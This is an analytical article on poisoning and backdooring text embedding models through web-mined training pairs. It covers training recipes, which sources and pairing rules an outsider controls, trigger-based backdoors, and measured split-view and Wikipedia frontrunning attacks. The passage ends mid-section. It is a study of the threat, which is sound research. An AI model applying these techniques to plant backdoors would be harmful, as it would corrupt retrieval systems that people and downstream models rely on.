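# Poisoning the web-mined text pairs used to pretrain embedding models

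## How embedding models learn from web text pairs, and what poisoning them would mean

A text embedding model, or embedder, is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that related texts get similar vectors. Search engines use embedders to match queries with documents, and other programs use them to sort texts into groups or classes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also relies on them to find passages relevant to a question, which a language model then uses to write its answer. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that 150 or more embedders have been released in recent years.

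Many embedding models learn much of their skill from text pairs that developers gather automatically from the web. A text pair is two texts assumed to belong together, such as a forum question and its answer, which serve as one training example. Strangers write most of this text, and on many sites anyone can add to it. An outsider might therefore be able to plant a hidden behaviour in an embedding model just by publishing text where developers collect their pairs, without uploading a model or dataset. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack from start to finish. The evidence for separate parts of it comes from training recipes, measurements of web datasets, known manipulation of websites, calculation, controlled experiments and studies of filters, and much of it concerns related kinds of model.

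### Searching with vectors

*Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, as a sample of the data used to train E5, Microsoft's family of embedding models. A user asks whether killing Python will cause problems for Apache, a web server, and the reply is that the two are unrelated unless the user's own application uses Python.

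Suppose a company wants its staff to find answers like this one. It runs every passage in its collection through the embedder once, in advance, and stores the vectors in an index. E5's base version produces 768 numbers for each passage, however short or long the passage is. When an employee types a query, the same model turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system scores each stored passage by cosine similarity,

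cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The passages with the highest scores come back, either to the employee or to a language model that writes a reply from them. Because the comparison runs on vectors and not on words, someone who asks about stopping a script on a live site may get the Apache answer even though the two texts share hardly a word.

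The same property makes the system hard to check. A keyword search can show users which words matched, but they can't tell from a cosine score why a passage was retrieved. In a RAG system, they may never see the list of passages.

### How an embedder learns

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model. The base version of E5 starts from BERT, which learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words. With only this training, BERT is poor at search. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 10.6 out of 100 on the retrieval tasks of MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models.

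The next stage, contrastive pre-training, uses the web pairs. It moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unpaired texts further apart. The Apache question and answer were paired because the answer stood beneath the question on the site and had upvotes. Nobody had to judge whether the answer was right, or even whether it answered the question. This is weak supervision, which takes pairs from the structure of a source, such as title and body, instead of from human labels. It scales well because it needs no human labelling. Wang and colleagues gathered about 1.3 billion pairs, then applied a consistency filter that kept a pair only if an embedding model ranked its passage near the top for its query among many random passages. The filter left about 270 million pairs.

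At each training step, E5 processed 32,768 pairs together. For the Apache question, the Apache answer counted as the right passage, and the passages from the other 32,767 pairs counted as wrong ones, called in-batch negatives. Training minimizes a loss function, which falls when the right passage scores above the wrong ones, regardless of whether the answer is true or honest. Over 20,000 steps, the model went through the data about two and a half times, so a pair planted once would appear two or three times.

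Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller labelled sets. E5 used two sets of questions with relevant passages and one set of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. Plain BERT scored 10.6 on retrieval, which rose to 42.9 after contrastive pre-training and 48.7 after fine-tuning. BERT fine-tuned without the web pairs scored 41.5. On these 2022 figures, a developer who dropped the web pairs to avoid poisoning would lose about seven points.

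This order of training is still common. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes weakly supervised pre-training followed by supervised training as the mainstream approach, and *REZE* (2026) calls the middle stage standard. The very small multilingual embedders in *Bekko Embedding* (2026) also start with weakly supervised pairs. IBM's *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) lists web-scraped title–body pairs among the training data.

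Language models now write more of the training material. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports keeping a large weakly supervised stage but filling it with 150 million synthetic pairs. A planted forum thread would not directly enter such a set. But part of IBM's synthetic data consists of questions that a language model wrote for real documents, some of them from Stack Overflow, so a stranger's text could still supply half of a pair.

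### Poisoning, backdoors and what an attacker might want

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) define poisoning as an attacker adding a set P of harmful examples to a training set X. The developer trains on the union, X′ = X ∪ P, and gets a model that works well in most situations but behaves as the attacker intended in others. The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned. If an attacker had supplied 270 of E5's 270 million pairs, the rate would have been 0.0001%. These definitions also apply to text embedders, but the paper's measurements may not, because they come from attacks on models that match images with captions.

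A backdoor is a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. In the image experiments, the trigger was a small checkerboard patch. For text, it can be a word, a phrase or a symbol. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) used the words "author" and "how" and a double hash sign. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A developer who does not know a rare trigger will probably not include it in any test query, and without it the benchmark scores look normal.

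The obvious use of a backdoor in an embedder is to make any query that contains a trigger retrieve a passage the attacker chose. The Apache question would still return the Apache answer, unless it contained the trigger. The poisoned pairs would have to teach the model to place all triggered queries near one point in the vector space. The victim's index must also hold a passage near that point, which an outsider who has never heard of the victim cannot arrange directly.

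An attacker can also shift the embeddings of one named topic without using a trigger. If texts about Apache were embedded closer to texts about a rival product, anyone who searched for Apache would get the rival's pages. This resembles what Carlini and Terzis call targeted poisoning, in which the model mishandles one specific input, but a topic is a wider target because people phrase it in countless ways. Honest pairs about Apache would presumably counteract this shift, so an obscure topic, which has fewer of them, should be easier to move than a famous one. Users would also encounter the fault in ordinary searches, without typing a trigger word.

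A cruder attack would try to lower the model's overall quality, but this looks hard to do from outside. Wang and colleagues trained one version of E5 on all the unfiltered pairs and another on the filtered 270 million. The first averaged 50.0 across six retrieval datasets and the second 51.6, so including the billion or so pairs that the filter rejects lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Ordinary junk differs from text written to do harm, but the comparison suggests that an attacker would need an enormous amount of harmful text.

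### What the attacker can and cannot touch

The attacker can post on a forum, edit an open encyclopedia or put up a web page, as any member of the public can, but has no access to the model, the training code or the assembled dataset. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists much the same places (Wikipedia, social media, news platforms) as ways into the pre-training data of large language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same assumptions for language models. Its attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect, and so can influence the data only indirectly and probabilistically, but can run publicly released filtering tools. After training, the attacker has no control over how anyone uses the model.

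Much of the work on backdoors assumes a far stronger attacker, one who gives the victim a tampered model. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that changing a single word's vector put a backdoor in a text classifier. Xu and colleagues assume a malicious provider who can alter a retriever's parameters at will and then offers it for download, but doesn't change the victim's documents. In one of their set-ups, 2,752 of 30,252 training examples (9.1%) were poisoned. The same share of E5's pairs would be about 25 million. Success at that rate shows that an embedder can hold a backdoor, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could put one there. A company can protect itself from tampered models by refusing those from unknown uploaders, but this doesn't prevent the web attack, in which a reputable developer unknowingly does the harmful training.

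Other attackers plant passages in the victim's search index without changing the model, which the literature also calls "poisoning". *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) covers passages crafted to rank highly for many queries once they are in the index. In a *RAGuard* (2026) test at 10% poisoning, the share of relevant passages retrieved in the top five fell from 0.282 to 0.259, with the retriever's weights unchanged. Deleting the planted passage ends this kind of attack, but a poisoned embedder keeps its behaviour in every index built with it. One forum post might end up in both an index and a training set, so manipulated search results alone don't show that training was poisoned.

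### The links an attack needs

For the attack to succeed, the poisoned text must reach the developer's collection, form the intended pair, survive filtering and change the model in a way that matters in use.

Graf and colleagues put numbers on the early part of such a chain, for language models and for reader comments on web pages. They write the chance that a planted text ends up in the training data as

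P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered),

where each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers then replaced comments in stored copies of such pages and posted nothing live. In that simulation 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. The product is 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 100 documents in the final data would have to try roughly 75,000 pages.

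An estimate for embedders must also include the chance that the text forms the intended pair. A comment reaches a language model as part of a page's text, but to become half of a training pair, it must also appear where the pipeline extracts queries and passages. In E5's Stack Exchange data, an answer also needed upvotes. However, developers often take a forum from a snapshot, a file containing a copy of the site at one time, so a post that moderators leave up could be far more likely to be collected than a comment on a random page. The figure for embedders could therefore be higher or lower than 0.13%.

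| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The text reaches the collection | Training recipes, measurements of web datasets, observed manipulation of platforms | Whether any manipulator has had an embedder in view |
| The intended pair forms | Training recipes that give the pairing rules | The rules that developers do not publish |
| The pair survives filtering | Studies of filters | How a filter built for ordinary noise treats an attacker's text |
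| The pair changes the model | Calculation from the loss, and experiments in which researchers insert the poison themselves | Whether the effect holds among hundreds of millions of pairs and after fine-tuning |
| The change matters in use | Retrieval experiments | Whether real queries contain the trigger and real indexes hold the passage |

Poisoning an embedding model may not change the search results. Carlini and Terzis point out that someone who poisons a contrastive model can only try to control an embedding, and must then hope that this makes the system built on it go wrong. A planted association that lifts a passage from 5,000th place to 50th doesn't change the results of a search system that returns ten. The trigger must also still be in the query when the query reaches the embedder. Xu and colleagues worked with agentic search, in which a language model writes its own follow-up queries.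 Their system attached the user's original question to each follow-up query, so the trigger was always included. A system that passed on only the follow-up query might drop it.

As of October 2026, arXiv appears to have no paper that tests all five links of the chain on an embedding model, though companies may have run such tests privately. Zhang and colleagues discuss poisoning and backdoors in their survey, including *Apple of Sodom* (2022), which is presented as the first backdoor attack on text representations through contrastive learning. They describe no case in which the poison came from the open web. The closest work is by Graf and colleagues, who studied language models and tested the chain in two separate parts. They used simulated comments to test how poison could enter the data, and trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on measured amounts of poison to test its effect.

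## What published training recipes reveal about the sources of pairs

Developers describe where their pairs come from, and the rules for forming them, in papers and model cards. These documents are good evidence of exposure to poisoning. If a team reports training on 60 million Reddit pairs, for example, then Reddit users wrote part of its training data. But the documents don't show whether any of those users meant harm, or whether the model would have learned what they wanted.

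### E5's 270 million pairs

Wang and colleagues gave one of the fuller early accounts. Most of the 1.3 billion raw pairs in their collection, CCPairs, came from Reddit and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 270 million pairs remained after the consistency filter: 90 million from scientific papers, 69 million from Common Crawl, 60 million from Reddit, 24 million from Wikipedia, 19 million from Stack Exchange, 3 million from news sites and 6 million from smaller sets such as Yahoo Answers and WikiHow. The filter removed at least four in five of the Reddit and Common Crawl pairs, leaving 129 million out of more than 650 million.

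In the Reddit pairs, a post served as the query and a comment on it as the passage. One pair matches a question about what makes a good client with the reply that good clients respect schedules and pay on time. The data ran from 2018 to August 2022. Wang and colleagues dropped comments that were longer than 4,096 characters or had a score below 1. They describe the rest as upvoted, but Reddit counts a commenter's own vote, so a new comment starts at 1 and the score rule removed only comments that readers had voted down.

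The Stack Exchange rule was somewhat stricter. Each pair joined a question's title, with or without its longer description, to an upvoted answer. Users can't vote for their own answers, so at least one other account had to upvote each one.

For E5, Wang and colleagues took ordinary web pages from Common Crawl's August 2022 snapshot and paired a page's title, as the query, with a passage from the same page. Their software removed duplicates, sorted pages by language and discarded text to which a language model gave a low probability. Wikipedia pairs joined an article's name and a section heading ("Lexden History") to the passage under that heading. News pairs joined a headline or highlight to the story. The Wikipedia text came from a copy another research team published in 2020, so later edits could not have reached E5 that way.

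The papers came from S2ORC, the Allen Institute for AI's corpus of scientific articles. Each pair matched a paper's title with its abstract, its title with that of a paper it cited, or its abstract with that of a paper it cited. Neither side of a citation is obviously the query, so the developers picked one at random. They also gave S2ORC a sampling weight of 0.3 to stop the model from fitting science too closely. If the weight multiplies the number of pairs, S2ORC's share falls from a third to about 13%, and Reddit's rises from 22% to 29%. The number of pairs from a source is therefore only a rough guide to how much the model learns from it.

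### The same sources in other recipes

Reddit was an even larger source of pairs for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedder from 2021 that many developers still use. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* card lists 726 million pairs from Reddit comments of 2015 to 2018. Codesota's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page, which reproduces the card, gives a total of 1.17 billion pairs, so Reddit supplied 62% of them. The next largest sources were S2ORC and WikiAnswers, a question-and-answer site whose users marked duplicate questions. Another copy of the card, *Sentence-transformers*, lists 25 million Stack Exchange pairs that join a question's title to its body and 21 million that join the whole question to an answer. The larger all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on the same collection.

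A pair in this collection had only a small chance of influencing the model. The developers trained for 100,000 steps on 1,024 pairs at a time, or 102 million pairs in total, so at least 91% of the collection went unused. A pair's chances also depended on its dataset, because the developers set the probability of drawing from each dataset beforehand.

GTE, an embedder from Alibaba, shows how much that can matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General Text Embeddings with Multi-stage Contrastive Learning*, describe 788 million pairs from 33 datasets, to which they applied no filtering or cleaning. Social media supplied 41.5% of the pairs, web pages 18.7% and hyperlinks 13.4%. Community question-and-answer sites supplied only 1.5%. But Li and colleagues did not sample in proportion to size. They drew from dataset *i*, which holds n_i pairs, with probability

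p_i = n_i^0.5 / Σ_j n_j^0.5.

Under this rule, a dataset 100 times as large as another supplies only ten times as many training examples, so each pair in the smaller dataset appears ten times as often. GTE's two social media datasets average 164 million pairs, and its seven question-and-answer datasets average 1.7 million. If the datasets within each category were equal in size, a forum answer would have appeared in training nearly ten times as often as a social media comment. Poisoned pairs in a small source would then make up a larger share of the training examples than of the raw collection.

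The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used much the same sources for the English version of BGE, its family of embedding models. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), a review, lists them as Wikipedia, Common Crawl, Stack Exchange, Reddit, S2ORC and the sentence-transformers datasets, the public files used to train all-MiniLM.

Nomic AI has disclosed the most. In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) started with 470 million pairs from 29 datasets, kept 235 million after a consistency filter, and published the pairs and the training code. Of the pairs they kept, 28% come from Reddit, 23% from PAQ (a set of questions that language models generated from Wikipedia), and 16% from Amazon reviews. The three Stack Exchange sets total fewer than 200,000 pairs, or under 0.1%, compared with 7% in E5. A poisoning campaign on Stack Exchange that affected E5 might therefore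 have little effect on Nomic Embed.

Other companies are less open. Nussbaum and colleagues note that Microsoft released neither E5's data nor its training code, and they criticize the GTE and Jina teams for not detailing their sources. That seems harsh on the GTE team, Li and colleagues, who name many of their sources and give counts by category. The criticism fits Jina AI better. *Multi-Task Contrastive Learning for 8192-Token Bilingual Text Embeddings* (Mohr, Krimmel and colleagues, 2024) reports 518 million English, 211 million German and 111 million Spanish pairs for Jina's bilingual models. It lists the kinds of source, including Common Crawl titles and Wikipedia sections, but doesn't break down the totals.

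*Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (Nussbaum and Duderstadt, 2025) compares nine multilingual embedding models, including versions of E5, Jina and Snowflake's Arctic Embed. Only the paper's own model, Nomic Embed v2, came with its pre-training data. An outsider who suspected poisoning in any of the other eight would have no pairs to search.

| Model | Mined pairs | From Reddit or social media | What the developers disclose |
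|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (2021) | 1.17 billion, at most 102 million of them used | 62% | Counts for each dataset, training script |
| E5 (2022) | 270 million | 22% | Counts for each source |
| GTE (2023) | 788 million | 41.5% | Counts by category, sampling rule |
| Multilingual E5 (2023) | About 1 billion | 16% | Counts for each source |
| Nomic Embed v1 (2024) | 235 million | 28% | Counts for each dataset, code, the pairs themselves |
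| Jina bilingual models (2024) | 518 million English, 211 million German, 111 million Spanish | No figure | Counts by language, kinds of source |
| Nomic Embed v2 (2025) | 1.6 billion | About 4% | Counts by language, code, the pairs themselves |

These collections overlap because developers reuse each other's files. The sentence-transformers datasets went into Nomic Embed v1, BGE, E5's small "others" category and, as a 10-million-pair sample, multilingual E5. Nomic Embed v2 uses the same English pairs as v1. A poisoned pair in one of the shared files could have reached several companies' models over several years. But reuse also keeps attackers out, because a new Reddit post can't change a finished file.

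### Who writes each half of a pair

To make a model associate a trigger with a chosen passage, an attacker needs the trigger in one half of a pair and the passage, or something close to it, in the other. How hard this is depends on the pairing rule as much as on the site. E5 pairs a Reddit post with a comment, which is usually by a different author, while Nomic Embed pairs the post's title with its body, so the same person writes both halves.

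In most of Nomic Embed v1's pairs, the same person or group wrote both halves. Reddit posts, paper titles with abstracts, and abstracts with the body of the same paper come to 107 million pairs. Amazon reviews add 39 million if each pair joins a review's title to its text, as in the sentence-transformers version, which brings the total to 62% of the collection. Whoever wrote a pair also decided what its two halves had in common. That doesn't mean an attacker could easily have written these pairs, since a scientific paper takes far more effort than a Reddit post.

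A citation gives an author less control over the text in a pair but more control over which texts are connected. Someone writing a new paper can't change the title of a famous old one, but can cite it, and a recipe like E5's may then pair the two. Li and colleagues applied the same idea to the web, where anyone with a website can link to someone else's page. They paired the text around a hyperlink with text from the linked page, and collected 106 million pairs this way from web pages, Wikipedia and academic citations.

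In a comment pair, the attacker writes the comment, which is the passage, and chooses which post to put it under. Someone else has usually written the post, which is the query, so any trigger the query must contain has to be there already. The published E5 rules don't require the poster and commenter to be different people, so one person could in principle write both.

| Pair | Who writes the query half | Who writes the passage half | What links the halves |
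|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post and comment (E5, GTE) | Any Reddit user | Any Reddit user | The comment's place under the post; in E5, also a score of at least 1 |
| Reddit title and body (Nomic) | Any Reddit user | The same user | They belong to one post |
| Stack Exchange question and answer (E5) | Any user | Any user | The answer's place under the question, plus an upvote |
| Web page title and text (E5, GTE, Jina) | The site's owner | The site's owner | They share a page |
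| Question and answer on a help page (Jina) | The site's owner | The site's owner | The layout of the page |
| Wikipedia heading and passage (E5, Jina) | Any editor, if other editors let it stand | Any editor, on the same condition | The structure of the article |
| Paper title and abstract (E5, GTE, Nomic) | The paper's authors | The same authors | They belong to one paper |
| Paper and cited paper (E5, Nomic) | The citing or the cited authors | The other group | The citing authors' reference |
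| Text around a hyperlink and linked page (GTE) | The author of the link | The owner of the linked page | The link |
| News headline and story (E5) | A newsroom | The same newsroom | They belong to one article |
| Duplicate questions (all-MiniLM, Nomic) | Any user | Any user | A user's mark that they match |
| Search query and web passage (MS MARCO) | A person using the search engine | The web page's author | A human judge |
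| Generated question and real document (PAQ, IBM's Granite) | A language model | The document's author | The model wrote the question for that document |

Sites differ in how easily a stranger can add text and keep it there. Opening a Reddit account takes minutes. So does registering a domain, where an attacker can publish web pages without anyone's permission. Wikipedia's editors undo many bad changes, preprint servers screen submissions, and newspapers don't normally print what strangers send in.

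In their survey of embedders, Zhang and colleagues mention two sources that are not in the table: code with its description, from GitHub, and pairs that developers create by running a search and matching each text with what it retrieves. An existing model, rather than a person, links the texts in a retrieved pair, so any fault in that model could pass into a model trained on the pair.

### Search queries in public and private data

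Search engines are an especially useful source of pairs because they record what people searched for and which pages answered their questions. MS MARCO, the best-known public example, pairs questions from users of Microsoft's Bing with web passages that human judges marked as useful. GooAQ, one of the small sets in CCPairs, takes its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and its answers from the boxes that Google shows above its search results. Whoever wrote the web page supplies the answer, but Google's software matches it to the question.

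Neither GooAQ nor MS MARCO contributes many queries to pre-training. GooAQ makes up about 0.5% of Nomic Embed v1's pairs. Wang et al. and Li et al. both included MS MARCO's web pages in their pre-training data, but Li et al. used the page titles as queries instead of what Bing users typed.

MS MARCO's queries matter far more in fine-tuning. They account for 47% of the examples (485,120 of 1.03 million) that Nussbaum and Duderstadt used to fine-tune Nomic Embed v2. Microsoft finished collecting the queries years ago, so a person who searches Bing now can't change them.

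Forum text also appears in fine-tuning data. Reddit and Stack Exchange supplied about 300,000 of the 1.7 million fine-tuning examples for Nomic Embed v1, and Stack Overflow supplied a quarter of those for v2. This is a small amount of text, but because the fine-tuning sets are also small, each example is a larger share of the data. One of v2's million fine-tuning examples has about 1,500 times the share that one pair has among its 1.6 billion pre-training pairs. Fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate, so an example's influence may not grow by the same factor. A developer who inspected only the mined pairs would still miss this other source of text written by strangers.

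Private logs are harder to assess. Snowflake says it pre-trained its first Arctic Embed models on a mixture of public datasets and proprietary web search data. Nussbaum and colleagues found few published details about how OpenAI and Voyage train their commercial embedders, so it is unclear whether those companies use logs. Li and colleagues complain more generally that earlier work relied on in-house data.

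A company with a live search engine could keep adding new queries to its training set, whereas MS MARCO and GooAQ no longer change. Anyone able to search could then write the query half of a pair. If the company paired queries with the results people clicked, users would also choose which result went with each query. This is an inference from how search logs generally work, and Snowflake has not published enough for outsiders to check whether it applies to Arctic Embed.

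### What embedders of 2025 and 2026 train on

E5 is now mainly of historical interest, but its successors still use mined pairs, in a different mixture. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) describes about a billion pairs. Reddit, news, web pages from a multilingual version of Common Crawl, and translated sentences each supply 160 million, Wikipedia supplies 150 million, and S2ORC and Stack Exchange supply 50 million each.

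Nussbaum and Duderstadt relied more on the open web. All of their roughly 1.4 billion non-English pairs come from that same multilingual crawl and from news pages. Reddit appears only in the English part and makes up about 4% of all pairs. Google has described a similar first stage for Gemini Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, both from 2025, that pairs titles with text from crawled web pages. IBM still listed such pairs for Granite in 2026.

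This shift doesn't necessarily reduce exposure. A web page's owner writes both the title and the text, while a Reddit commenter usually writes only one half of a pair. But there are far more web pages, so an attacker would probably control a smaller share of them. Whether embedders have become harder to poison depends on which difference matters more, and the recipes don't show which does.

Languages with less training data may be more vulnerable to poisoning. Nomic Embed v2's training data has 235 million English pairs but only 16,384 each for Yoruba, Xhosa and Tagalog. A hundred planted pairs would make up 0.00004% of the English data and 0.6% of the Yoruba data. Each training batch held 16,384 pairs from a single dataset, so if every language formed its own dataset, all the Yoruba pairs were used in one step. A single step may be too little to teach a backdoor, and nobody appears to have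 tested this. Still, a risk estimate based on the total of 1.6 billion pairs would not account for how little honest text there is to outweigh a planted association in a language like Yoruba.

Some developers have dropped the mined pairs. E5-Mistral and GritLM, two embedders that start from large language models, were trained in a single stage on smaller datasets. E5-Mistral's data includes 500,000 synthetic examples, for which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the tasks, queries and passages. The instruction-following version of multilingual E5 uses the same examples in addition to its billion mined pairs. An outsider could have influenced these examples only by influencing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

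Alibaba made the synthetic retrieval pairs for Qwen3 Embedding by having a Qwen3 language model generate queries that different kinds of users might ask about documents from its own pre-training corpus. Much of such a corpus comes from the web, so an unknown person could still have written the passage, as in IBM's synthetic data. PAQ used a similar method on Wikipedia in 2021, and its questions make up almost a quarter of the training pairs for Nomic Embed v1, which otherwise appears to be trained on mined data.

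When a model generates the question from a document, the attacker no longer directly controls the query half of the pair. The model might copy an odd phrase from the document into the question, or it might generate a question about something else on the page and leave the phrase out. An attacker who needs a trigger in the query would depend on the model copying the phrase, and developers don't report how often that happens.

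## Measurements of how web datasets can be altered before training

An attacker who knows where developers collect text must still get a change into the copy they train on. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how often someone with little money and no inside knowledge could have done that. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the resulting damage. The measurements cover image datasets and Wikipedia, and only those for Wikipedia concern text that embedding models train on.

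A dataset of several billion images is expensive to store and distribute, and copyright and privacy rules may forbid distributing it. Its makers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images from the original sites. If an address gets a new owner after the makers recorded it, that owner can serve users a different image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

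Frontrunning poisoning exploits the fact that Wikipedia's text is distributed as snapshots. Anyone can edit an article shortly before Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, copies it, and the snapshot keeps the change even if editors undo it minutes later.

### Buying expired domains

The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee to keep it, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired names a registrar was offering for sale. A buyer would control the images at those addresses but not the captions, which are part of the published dataset.

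| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Full downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

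Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new lists contain some too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile the list. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for $60 a year or less. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

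Control of a web address matters only if people still download from it, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. Many came from search engines and other crawlers, so the researchers counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and when those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

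They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, namely domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, where they inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered images. The search found no evidence that anyone was exploiting expired domains by 2022, but it would have missed an attacker who changed images without buying a domain, for instance by breaking into a website.

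### A simulated attack on LAION-400M

The researchers then tested whether replaced images would affect a model. They trained an open version of CLIP, a contrastive model that matches images with captions, on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object classes, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were hosted on domains that could be bought. They replaced all 1,000 images with the same unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. The 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model labeled the picture as the chosen class in 60% of cases.

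A second set of attacks targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The researchers placed ten harmless pictures under captions that LAION had marked unsafe, again 1,000 times each. The filter then flagged about 90% of the pictures as unsuitable.

Each set had only ten targets, so 60% means six pictures and 90% means nine. All twenty attacks shared one training run, so the model was trained on roughly 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005% of the data. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether one attack alone would have worked as well. Each attack affected a single picture known in advance, and none planted a trigger that would work on any input.

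Still, the attacker in this test controlled only one half of each pair, as a Reddit commenter usually does. If this result for images carried over to text, someone could tie a passage to a word by attaching the passage to many existing queries that contain the word. One practical difference is that E5's developers removed duplicates from their Common Crawl text, which might have eliminated most copies of a passage repeated 1,000 times.

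### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can't buy a Wikipedia article, and editors undo most vandalism quickly. Carlini and colleagues examined edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and found that half of all reversions came within about five minutes. If an attacker made a harmful edit at a random time, editors would therefore probably revert it before the next snapshot.

In 2022, it was possible to predict when Wikimedia would copy an article. Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the start time and progress of each run. Several programs copied the articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed each time, and took almost a day to finish. An article's place in the last run was therefore a good guide to its place in the next. Carlini and colleagues predicted most copying times to within about half an hour.

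They then combined these predictions with the speed of reversions. An edit fails if it comes after the article has already gone into the snapshot, or if it comes so early that editors undo it first. For edits made at a fixed offset *a* from the predicted time, the share that reaches the snapshot is

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σ_i (1 − r_i) × (1 − l_i),

where D is the set of articles, r_i is the chance that editors undo the edit to article *i* before it is copied, and l_i is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 if it does not. At the best offset, A was 0.065, or 6.5% of English articles.

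This figure looks low, given that 32% of reversions took more than an hour, because the researchers assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever they were uncertain. They knew only the interval in which each article was copied, so they counted an edit as too late if it came after the start of the interval, and assumed editors had until the end to undo it. They also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article.

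Other simplifications favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the best offset after seeing the data, and they left out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one user can edit and its bans on misbehaving accounts, which they say would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5%. For ethical reasons they made no live edits, so they used the comments editors leave when undoing a change to infer how quickly edits are reverted. The figure also does not cover edits that nobody notices. A subtle change that stays up for months will be in the next snapshot no matter when the attacker makes it.

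At a success rate of 6.5% per edit, an attacker would need about 15,400 well-timed edits to get 1,000 altered articles into one snapshot. If each article supplied one poisoned pair and every pair passed the filter, the poisoned pairs would make up 0.0004% of E5's training pairs. That is close to the rate in the LAION test, but Wikipedia's editors would find it hard to overlook an account or group of accounts making thousands of bad edits within a day.

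Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found a median of 8.2% and a range of 0.95% to 25.3%. Twenty-two of the 35 were easier to poison than English. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times are easier to predict. Some of the lowest estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may be too low because the researchers had few edits to go by and could place the copying times only within wide intervals. These results matter more for multilingual embedders, which often have little other text in a small language.

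### How the copies behind text pairs differ

Split-view poisoning mostly fails against text pairs because it needs a dataset distributed as a list of URLs, and E5's main sources were distributed as stored text. Wang and colleagues downloaded files that already contained the posts, articles and pages, so later changes to the original websites could not have affected them.

| Source of E5's pairs | Copy that E5 used | Could a later change to the website reach it? | What a planted text needs to enter a new copy |
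|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | A copy that another team published in 2020 | No | To be live when Wikimedia copies the article |
| Stack Exchange | A dump on the Internet Archive | No | To be live when the company makes its quarterly dump |
| Reddit | The Pushshift archive, 2018 to August 2022 | No | To be live when the archive collects it |
| Common Crawl | One snapshot, from August 2022 | No | To be online when the crawler visits |
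| Scientific papers | The S2ORC corpus | No | To be in a paper that the corpus includes |
| News | Not stated | Only if the stories came as a list of links | To be in a published story |

News is the one possible exception, and it supplied only about 1% of E5's pairs. Text takes up far less space than images, so developers of text datasets have less reason to publish only links. Copyright could still give them a reason to do so, and expired domains would then become a danger for text datasets too.

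Attackers can be much less certain of success when a dataset stores the text itself. With the image datasets, an attacker could read the published list, buy a domain on it and know that every later download would include the new image. Someone who wants to poison text pairs has to act before the text is copied, without knowing which copy a developer will choose. It was therefore already too late to poison the data used in Wang and colleagues' recipe when they published it.

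### Common Crawl and Reddit

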